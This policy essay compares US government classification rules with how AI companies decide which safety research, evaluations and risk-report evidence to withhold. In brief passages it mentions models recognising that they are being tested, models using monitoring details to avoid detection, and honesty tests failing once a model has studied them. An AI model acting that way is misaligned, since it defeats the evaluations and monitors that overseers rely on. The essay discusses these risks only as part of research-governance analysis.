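# Classifying and Declassifying Safety Research at AI Companies

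## How government secrets are classified, and what AI companies keep back

Classifying information limits who may see it to a stated group of people, and declassifying it removes that limit. Governments have long had formal systems for both, chiefly to protect military plans, intelligence sources and weapons designs. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar choices about their safety research, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for ways to keep models under human control, and reporting on how much risk a model carries. Outside researchers and the public could use much of this work, but some of it could also help an attacker or a competitor. Company staff have to decide what to publish, often before anyone outside knows that the work exists.

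The United States government publishes the rules of its classification system, and an oversight office reports every year on how agencies follow them. AI developers can therefore study how those rules have worked, although company secrets have a different legal basis. Government classification has legal force, whereas a company's restrictions rely on contracts with staff and partners, access controls in its computer systems, and trade-secret law.

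### Executive Order 13526

In the United States, presidents have set classification policy more regularly than Congress, which has passed statutes on parts of the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Presidents set it by executive order, a directive that binds the agencies under them. These orders typically settle who may classify information, at what levels, who may see it, and how and when agencies release it. The most notable exception to these orders is information about nuclear weapons, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026.

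The current rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which replaced a 1995 order and its later amendments. Michael Thomas, who directs the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system, wrote in August 2026 that this order still defines the rules for classified information, in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). No replacement appears to have followed by early December. One could come quickly, since a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, and Thomas had already reported in the office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) that his team was working with National Security Council staff to evaluate and improve the system.

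The first decision to protect a piece of information is an "original classification". An official may make one only if four conditions hold:

- The official has original classification authority, which is written permission to make such decisions.
- The government owns or controls the information, or it came from work by or for the government.
- The subject falls into one of eight categories. These include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure.
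- The official has reason to expect that disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage also determines the level of classification. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably cause "damage" to national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The order gives no examples or thresholds to distinguish the levels. It defines damage as harm to national defence or foreign relations, but Harper considers the phrase too vague and thinks Congress should have a task force define it strictly. Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and if they have significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one.

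Few people hold original classification authority. It belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing. They must delegate it no more than the work requires. Everyone with this authority must train at least once a year, including on how to avoid classifying too much, and anyone who misses the training loses the authority until they complete it. Employees and contractors without the authority who come across information that seems to need protection must guard it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

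Most marking is derivative. A person who summarises or restates classified material in a new document does not need original classification authority. They copy the existing markings or follow a classification guide, which lists what to protect, at what level and for how long.

An official who makes an original classification decision must mark the document with the level, their identity and office, a concise reason, and the date or event that ends protection. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date or event, protection lasts ten years by default, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Officials cannot leave the end date open, apart from narrow exceptions such as the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. To read the document, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know",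 meaning that their official work requires that information.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

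Three bodies oversee classification and declassification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, issues directives that bind agencies and inspects how they classify. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), a group of senior officials from several departments, rules on appeals from people who want information declassified, and only the president can overturn its rulings. The Public Interest Declassification Board is purely advisory and has nine members, five chosen by the president and four by congressional leaders, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

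### What an AI developer holds

Safety methods, such as ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests or detecting that it is deceiving its users, are the most obvious candidates for publication. Publishing a method lets other developers adopt it and outside researchers look for its flaws. But it may also show attackers how to get around the safeguard, and it may help a rival build a better product, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. Negative results, from experiments in which a method failed, are more likely to go unpublished because outsiders don't know to ask for them. Publishing these results helps others avoid repeating the failed experiments and shows how weak a safeguard is.

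When developers run evaluations, or tests, on their models, they can publish the scores and keep the questions secret. They often have reason to, because questions on the open internet can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well from memory. In tests of behaviour, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called "evaluation awareness". When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, examined Anthropic's case for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, the tests for whether the model acts against its developer's wishes. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. A model trained on published test scenarios would presumably recognise them more easily.

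Developers also write documents that pull such evidence together. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and test results. A risk report goes further by making a case about how dangerous the developer's models are. These documents often exist in more than one version. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and prepared a redacted one for the public. In August 2026, it similarly shared a private version of a broader report with METR and published a different one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can hardly judge such a disagreement from the public version alone.

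The remaining material concerns how the company runs: its computing resources, its security measures, how it monitors its models, and how much its staff rely on them. Details of security and monitoring are useful to a thief, and perhaps to a model trying to avoid detection. But a safety argument can also depend heavily on this kind of material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists three internal sources that the report substantially relied on: test suites for AI research skills, monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating the company's work, and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic summarised the results in the report but left out the underlying evidence. METR saw some of that evidence through other work with the company, but did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

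### Where a company is unlike a state

The government can enforce secrecy against more people than a company can. The sanctions in Executive Order 13526 apply to government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees, who can lose their access, their authority to classify, or their jobs. For other people the government has criminal law, above all the Espionage Act of 1917, whose text also covers people without a security clearance. A company can dismiss an employee, sue a partner for breach of contract, or sue someone who obtained a trade secret by improper means. It cannot prosecute anyone, and trade-secret law gives it no claim against a researcher who finds the same result independently. A developer that withholds a finding may therefore keep it secret only until someone else discovers it.

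The two systems can overlap. In June 2026 another White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, included a section on the secure deployment of frontier models that directed several agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. Results from such a process can be government secrets even when a company owns the model. A developer may then hold restricted results from both the government's tests and its own, and be free to release only its own.

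Under the Freedom of Information Act, members of the public can also request records from federal agencies. They can ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release, and appeal to ISCAP if it refuses. These rights have limits and could be weakened. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* described a 2026 proposal to let the defence secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified. Private companies have no comparable general duty to disclose records. Some laws require them to publish specific documents, such as the safety frameworks covered by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, but outsiders have no general right to request records of a developer's failed experiments. METR gained its access by agreement, and the terms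 of its 2026 assessments allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information from what METR published.

Competition makes a company's motives for secrecy harder to judge. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Withholding such information can serve safety, since faster progress everywhere leaves less time to make models safe, but it also serves a company's commercial interests. Readers who cannot see the redacted passages cannot tell how much each reason mattered. US rules forbid officials to classify information in order to restrain competition,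 whereas businesses commonly and lawfully keep secrets to protect an advantage over competitors.

Publishing can also be profitable, though, because a reassuring safety result can attract customers and recruits. Developers are therefore more likely to publish selectively than to stay silent altogether, since they gain more from releasing flattering findings than unflattering ones. Governments face the same temptation, which is presumably why the order bans classifying information to avoid embarrassment.

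Finally, AI safety findings often go out of date sooner than government secrets. The government's default is to classify information for ten years when officials can't determine an earlier date for release. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had a successor by August, and in early November METR published a critique of part of that successor and a new assessment of the company as of October. Even a few weeks can change the evidence. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Some material stays dangerous much longer, such as a test question that contains instructions for a weapon, but a developer that copied the government's default would keep many findings secret until they were only of historical interest.

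### The person who marks the document

At both government agencies and AI companies, the person deciding whether to release a document is often safer restricting it, even when publishing would be better for everyone else. Suppose an agency analyst or a company reviewer has a document that is probably harmless. If they release it and harm follows, the harm is visible and the decision can be traced to them. If they restrict it unnecessarily, the people affected never learn what they missed, such as a researcher who repeats a failed experiment or a legislator who votes without a relevant fact.

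This argument is based on incentives, not on a measurement of how often such mistakes occur. It may also apply less well to companies, because many AI researchers build careers on publication and will push for release in a way that few intelligence analysts can. But the researcher who wants the credit is often not the person who approves the paper. A lawyer or security officer who approves a release gains little from its success and may well be blamed for a leak.

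The government has tried to correct this imbalance. Officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify in violation of the order face the same range of sanctions as those who disclose secrets. Agencies must give employees who challenge a classification in good faith an impartial review and protect them from retribution. The handling of classified information also counts in performance ratings. Harper thinks these measures are too weak in practice. She describes "reflexive secrecy as a matter of routine" and proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and cash awards for staff whose challenges succeed.

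Almost none of these practices requires the powers of a state. An AI company could require a named decision-maker, a written reason and an end date for every restriction, publish when in doubt, and reward employees who successfully challenge a restriction. The appeals process would be harder to copy. A federal employee whose agency rejects a challenge can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), where officials from other departments decide. An employee of an AI company usually has to appeal to managers who answer to the same executives as the person who restricted the document.

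## What harm can justify withholding a safety finding

A company that demands a written reason for every restriction still has to decide which reasons count. Philosophers call the general problem an "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom listed more than thirty kinds. An AI developer mostly needs five grounds:

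- Misuse: the finding would help someone who wants to do harm, as a reliable method of getting weapons advice from a model would.
- Dangerous competition: the finding would help rivals build powerful systems faster, which leaves everyone less time to make those systems safe.
- The developer's own security: the finding would show a thief, or a model trying to avoid detection, where the company's defences are weak.
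- Spoiled tests: publishing a test's questions would let later models learn the answers in training.
- Self-interest: the finding would cost the company a commercial advantage or embarrass it.

Bostrom had terms for most of these, such as "enemy hazard" for information that strengthens an opponent and "development hazard" for progress that creates dangerous abilities whoever holds them. He had none for spoiled tests. (His "spoiler hazard" concerns the fun of not knowing how a football match ended.)

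One document can raise several of these worries. For example, an account of how a company's monitoring missed a misbehaving model could help a thief and also embarrass the company. The worries call for different restrictions, so it helps to separate them. If misuse is the only worry, the company can share the finding in confidence with another developer's safety team. If it won't, it probably has a competitive reason as well.

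### Commercial advantage and embarrassment

A 1982 US executive order on national security information banned classifying information to hide violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The current order, from the Obama administration, has almost the same wording but also forbids officials to keep information classified, or fail to declassify it, for those reasons. An official who inherits a properly classified document therefore cannot keep it classified just because it has become embarrassing.

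A company can adopt the ban on using secrecy to hide violations or embarrassment, but hardly the ban on using it to restrain competition, since a developer that gave away every training technique might soon have no money for safety research. The company can still record a commercial secret as commercial rather than as a safety measure. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on how access to secrets gives insiders status and power.

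Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes an economic version of this point about access to AI models. Keeping a model behind a company's own service protects subscription revenue, usage data and control of the platform, whether or not it improves anyone's security. A company that gains these benefits while outsiders bear the loss of protection may restrict access more than is good for society. Commey adds that a company may also release too much if openness wins it customers while other people bear the harm from misuse.

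One reasonable argument for sparing people some embarrassment is that it protects frank discussion. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, where starting to publish detailed transcripts seemed to discourage dissent and lower the quality of debate. An AI company could reasonably keep early drafts and the minutes of a safety meeting private for this reason. The argument does not apply to experimental results, because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to speak freely.

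Dangerous competition is the reason for withholding a finding that is hardest to tell apart from self-interest, as with Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence and Google DeepMind's reported embargo on some of its papers. A reviewer can at least ask how the finding would affect a rival's models. If it would mainly make them safer, concern about dangerous competition is a reason to publish it. The concern may be a genuine reason to withhold a finding that would mainly make them more capable. Many findings would do both, and the company should then say so in its written reason.

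### Spoiled tests

The best-documented example of a spoiled test is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). A model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which automated tests grade. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and used scores like these to track models' abilities under its safety framework.

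In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, only one of which concerns publication. That reason is that the problems and their solutions were on the open internet, where developers gather training data. To see how much models had absorbed, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Google's model did so for one task given only its ID number. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had seen.

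The other reason was that many of the problems were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix could fail. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

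Secrecy would have helped with the leaked answers, but it would have made the faulty grading harder for outsiders to discover. OpenAI called for more privately written tests and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in the meantime. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A developer could publish most of this and still keep the questions private.

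### Four claims behind a decision to withhold

For misuse, dangerous competition and the developer's own security, the case for withholding depends on four claims:

1. Publication would give a harmful actor something it lacks.
2. The actor would not soon get it another way.
3. The harm would exceed the value of the finding to defenders and critics.
4. A narrower cut, such as removing one passage, would not prevent the harm.

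If any of them is false, the company should publish at least part of the finding. Most of this reasoning comes from Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which responded to a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe thought the borrowed conclusions might not fit AI.

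### What the actor lacks

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that a publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. That level of ability depends on what is published. A scientific insight matters most to experts who nearly had it already, while code helps people with less skill, and a finished model helps people who cannot afford to train one. A reviewer should therefore identify who would use the finding and which step it would give them. A theory of why a model's safeguards fail is useful mainly to specialists, but almost anyone could use a list of prompts that defeat them.

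Computer security researchers have long objected to this kind of withholding because an attacker may find a flaw even if nobody publishes it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it. Researchers now criticize reliance on secrecy as "security by obscurity". In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this experience to AI and warn that secrecy creates a false sense of safety and removes the outside scrutiny that gets flaws fixed.

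Computer security experts who object to secrecy as the main defence still concede that hiding a well-built system's design can make it harder to attack. Their field also accepts temporary secrecy. A researcher who finds a weakness usually tells the software maker first and waits for a fix before publishing. This practice supports a developer withholding a description of a weakness only while it is repairing that weakness.

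Hall and colleagues also identify a problem in AI for which they know no good parallel in security. When people know which measure decides an outcome, they aim at that measure, and it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Publishing the measure that an AI system optimises can therefore make the system less useful, even though outsiders need to know the measure to understand the system. The same problem applies to safety tests and monitors. Unlike a cipher, which can stay secure after its design is published, a test of honesty may stop working once a model has studied it.

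Another objection to withholding a finding is that the material is already public. Bostrom replies that an attacker has countless options and must search for the good ones, so pointing to the best of them can help the attacker. He calls this an "attention hazard". This argument has to be used sparingly because it could justify restricting almost any discussion of a known danger. Clumsy suppression also attracts attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

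### What the actor would get anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe describe three ways an attacker might get the knowledge in a paper even if it is withheld: discovering it, learning it from other attackers, or reading it in someone else's paper. They would disregard the third when deciding whether to publish. A researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow, because if everyone publishes on the assumption that someone else will, the assumption becomes true. This is a good way to set a standing policy, but it is less convincing for a single finding that a competitor is about to release, since withholding it would delay attackers very little.

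During the dispute over GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that less capable attackers matter too, and that many more people can reproduce a model from a paper than could have had the original idea.

A court considered a similar question in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced the design together from public information. The government sued to stop the article, accepting that the science was public but saying the danger lay in explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction,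 with some apprehension. That September the government dropped the case after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with similar information by another amateur, Charles Hansen. The magazine ran the article in November.

The government had a point about combining public facts. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification. But the injunction was a poor way to keep the secret. The states most likely to benefit from the article had fission bombs, wanted hydrogen bombs, and employed their own physicists. If two amateurs could work out this much, those physicists presumably could too. AI weakens this kind of protection further, because a capable model can search and combine public sources far faster than Morland could.

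The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the government to sue over a private citizen's article. Under the Act, unlike under the executive order, certain information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a student with no access to classified material. People who communicate such information can face fines and prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop them beforehand.

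Zhang and Henderson think the Act could well apply to a model's output if it explained how to build a nuclear bomb, even if the model had used only public sources. The Act might also apply to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if a developer released them openly and users could extract nuclear secrets from them. Both arguments are analogies to a single preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts. For safety research, the doctrine matters mainly to developers who test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, since a correct answer might be secret by law. It does not cover findings about deception, hacking or biology, because the Act applies only to nuclear information.

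### Whom withholding delays

Keeping a secret can gain time even if it will eventually get out, but the wrong people may benefit from that time. Commey models this for the open release of weights, not for research findings, and uses illustrative numbers rather than estimates from data.

Commey's model has two main groups, sophisticated adversaries and a broad population of defenders. If a company withholds its AI model, each group looks for a substitute, such as a foreign one or, for adversaries, a stolen one. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant rate, that the groups search independently, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. In the baseline case, adversaries succeed at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

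Under these assumptions, if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders get. Release makes a difference to a group only if it still has no substitute, and the chance of that after *t* years is e^(−λt) for a group with rate λ. After one year at the baseline rates, the chance is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, release therefore adds more to the defenders' expected capability.

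That does not settle whether release is better. Adversaries might get more use out of the model, and no one can recall weights once people have copied them. A third group, opportunistic attackers with few other options, gains almost the full benefit of release. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it came out best |
|---|---|
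| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then open release | 31.3% |
| Access only through the company | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Company-only access was best in 7.7% of cases with a narrow range and in 32.3% with a wide one. The shares are not probabilities, and a company could not use them to justify a decision.

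The result about head starts is more useful for research findings. Giving defenders early access helps only if they put protection in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take an average of two years to put protection in place, and adversaries take an average of three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps. A developer that shares a dangerous finding with a few defenders should therefore ask how quickly they can act on it.

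Commey also describes a case where restrictions slowed defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and staff there needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commercial models refused to help because the requests contained real attack code, so the team finished the work with an open-weight model on its own computers. This case involved limits on model behaviour rather than on access to research, but withholding a finding could also leave defenders with less help than they need.

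### The value to defenders and critics

How much defenders gain from publication depends on whether they can fix the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws, which a maker can often repair within weeks through automatic updates, with a weakness in master-key locks, published in 2003, that let people work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The locks couldn't be updated, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publication favors attackers even more with nuclear weapons, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

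Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are more like the locks, because they exploit ordinary social habits. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

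Many AI safety findings are easier to act on than a finding about master-key locks. If researchers discover a way around the safeguards of a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company can change the model or its filters for every user at once. Once the fix works, publishing the method carries little risk for that model, though the method may still work on others. If people have already downloaded the model's weights, the developer cannot make them install a fix, so the comparison with master-key locks is fairer.

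Publication also brings in people who find problems that insiders missed or ignored. Hall and colleagues describe how organisations released supposedly anonymous data, including Netflix viewing histories. Researchers had questioned the methods for years, but practice changed only after others published successful attacks that identified people in the data. That work also led to better methods of protecting privacy. AI developers may be similarly slow to act on a general warning that a safeguard is weak.

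Outside scrutiny can also help people evade a defence, because it spreads knowledge of how the defence works. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a model for generating fake news articles, found that filtering out the articles its own detector caught left ones that were harder to detect.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only how publication affects security. They leave out other benefits of openness, including scientific progress, and note separately that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account. A company that uses their framework alone will therefore undervalue publication. This matters most for findings that cast doubt on the company's own claims, because critics need those findings even if defenders can't use them to build anything.

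### A narrower cut

A researcher can publish an insight without the detailed results, or the results without the code, data or finished tools. US classification rules similarly require officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and, if the classified part is small, to put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. A developer that finds a way to defeat a model's safeguards could publish how often the method works and what kind of weakness it exploits, but withhold the exact prompts.

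Removing sensitive details from a report sometimes fails because the general idea is itself dangerous. Bostrom observes that showing something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can encourage others to repeat it and help them work out where to look. A visible redaction may also suggest to an adversary that the missing passage is valuable. But these problems are probably uncommon in safety research. Anyone who follows AI already knows that safeguards can fail, so the added danger usually lies in the working details. A developer that wants to withhold a whole report should have to explain why removing those details would not be enough.

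### The case for state-grade secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for much tighter secrecy in "Lock Down the Labs", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become decisive in military competition, and thought China could catch up by stealing either model weights or "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind new models. He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much as a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power. A person could pass them on in a short conversation.

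Aschenbrenner accepted that secrecy slows research, but argued that keeping a lead at 90% of full speed is better than moving faster and losing the lead to theft. No single company wants to slow down while its competitors do not, which he saw as a reason for common rules. He thought secrecy was feasible because trading firms protect equally portable secrets, and perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough. Against a determined state, he thought companies would need government help, including security clearances and isolated data centres. He also argued that the lead would help safety, because a country that was one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months, could pause to solve a safety problem.

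Aschenbrenner's best historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could work in a reactor. Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret, and he reluctantly agreed. The following year the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work, a mistake that Fermi's result could have corrected if it had been published. The German project turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed it.

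The secrecy worked because Bothe got his measurement wrong, which Fermi could not have foreseen. German scientists were able to do the experiment and did it within months. The example shows that a rival who is likely to find the answer may still fail, so withholding it can be worthwhile if the stakes are high enough.

Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and public evidence does not establish whether they did. Commey reports UK government tests of cyber abilities in which the best open-weight models, by July 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap could be this small without theft, but it suggests that secrecy about how to build capable models now delays competitors by months more often than years.

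Aschenbrenner's argument applies best to weights and to techniques that make models more powerful, and is much weaker for findings that mainly make models safer. He feared that a rival in a close race would skip safety precautions, but a rival has less reason to skip them if it can read how to take them with little effort.

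## Tiers of access, and the duty to say that something was left out

A developer that keeps a finding from the public still has to decide who may see it. It could share the finding with an outside evaluator, a government agency or a rival's safety team, or restrict it to the people who did the work. Organisations that handle many such findings usually sort them into tiers of access so that staff don't have to set new rules for each document.

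### What a tier has to specify

Staff who handle a document marked "confidential" also need to know who may see it, on what terms, for how long, and who made the decision, because the label restricts nothing by itself.

METR has to be strict about this because it holds secrets for several competing developers. In a post on how it protects them, METR (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". It restricts information about unreleased models most tightly. Only researchers evaluating a model can see its output, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Documents and chat channels have their confidentiality level as a prefix, so nobody has to remember it. Staff can share a document outside METR only if someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. METR's own methods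 and test tasks are open to more of its staff, and it eventually publishes much of that work.

The terms of access matter as much as who gets it. Two evaluators might read the same risk report, one free to publish criticism and the other needing the developer's approval for every sentence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, considers such terms for evaluators who get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Its design questions include how long the access lasts, what the evaluator may disclose, and to whom it can escalate a serious concern. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A tier that let evaluators read everything but publish nothing might help the developer find mistakes, but the public would learn little from it.

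A tier also needs a named decision-maker, as US classification markings do. If a document carries only the company's name, an employee or evaluator who thinks the restriction is wrong won't know whom to ask.

### The disclosure ladder

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) has the most fully developed set of tiers for safety research. It proposes a code of research practice that makes openness the default, and a four-level "disclosure ladder" for material too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

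| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: Public | Code, data where the law permits, the evaluation pipeline, overall results and a summary of the main uncertainties |
| L1: Public with redactions | The same kind of material without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and with a logged reason |
| L2: Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who try to replicate or break the result under agreed terms |
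| L3: Delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen or protections exist |

The ladder separates evidence for a claim from material that would give someone a new ability. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols, side-effect data and statistical analysis plans, but not the chemical route for making the drug.

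Researchers who withhold something under Navaie's code must list what they withheld, justify withholding it, explain how vetted outsiders can get access, and state a condition for revisiting the decision. A public log records the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld, and the names of the committee members who approved the restriction. The code's requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea mainly has to label conjecture, while a claim that a company uses to justify deploying a model has to meet every principle in the code.

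Current practice seems to fall well short of this. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), only one met a basic standard for transparency and disclosure. Navaie coded the papers alone and treats the result as indicative until a larger study is complete.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, worked out a different scheme for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Thurnherr considered what the British and American institutes should share with their counterparts in other countries, and sorted information by two questions: whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase security risks. The result was three groups:

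- "No brainers", which the institutes should share by default, such as definitions of an AI incident, standards for evaluation and testing software.
- A "gray area" for decision case by case, such as early research results, forecasts of AI abilities and detailed evaluation methods.
- "High trust" information, which they should not share with the whole network by default, such as model weights and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

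Thurnherr allows for sharing even high-trust information with a single trusted ally, or sharing a less detailed version of it. He also warns that an institute that shares too much may lose the companies' cooperation and then have less to share. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access faces the same risk.

Navaie asks how much of a study outsiders need to check it, and Thurnherr asks which outsiders would benefit from a piece of information. People who estimate the risk from AI are another audience with particular needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and concludes that progress in the field will depend partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure". In the methods it reviews, modellers break a disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each one. A single score for "cyber ability" is of limited use for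 this. Success rates for each step of an attack would often be enough without the attack code, and a developer could share them much more widely.

### Who may see it, and when

Navaie's ladder combines two decisions that a developer should make separately: who sees the material (controlled access, L2) and when it becomes public (delayed release, L3). Many findings need both levels. For example, a developer that discovers a way around a common safeguard might tell other developers' safety teams today and the public in two months, once all the developers have fixed the flaw.

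The L3 label also leaves out who may read the material during the delay. One developer could show it to three evaluators and another to nobody, and both could correctly call it delayed release. Although L3 is at the top of the scale, it can be less restrictive in the long run than L2, because delayed material eventually becomes public and controlled material may never be released. The scale has no level for material that should stay inside the company indefinitely.

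Thurnherr's scheme handles timing better in one case, by treating it as a reason to widen the audience rather than as a separate tier. Results of an institute's pre-deployment tests count as high-trust information until the model is deployed, then move to the gray area because they have become less useful to a competitor.

US classification markings also list the level separately from the date or event that ends protection. An AI developer could do the same by recording who may see a document now and what will change that.

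### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

Readers can tell that something is missing from a report if the developer blacks out a paragraph, but not if the developer deletes the paragraph and closes the gap. The legal scholar David Pozen explored this difference for government secrets in his 2010 article "Deep Secrecy". Outsiders know that a shallow secret exists but not what it is, while they don't know that a deep secret exists at all. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, what kinds of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out.

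Outsiders can challenge a secret only if they know it exists. Someone who asks a US agency to review a classified document has to describe it well enough for the agency to find it. If a requester sues under the Freedom of Information Act, the court often makes the agency list the records it is withholding and the legal ground for each. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case in which the court objected that a requester could hardly argue against secrecy without knowing what the government held. A notice beside a redaction in a risk report similarly gives an evaluator, a journalist or an employee something specific to dispute.

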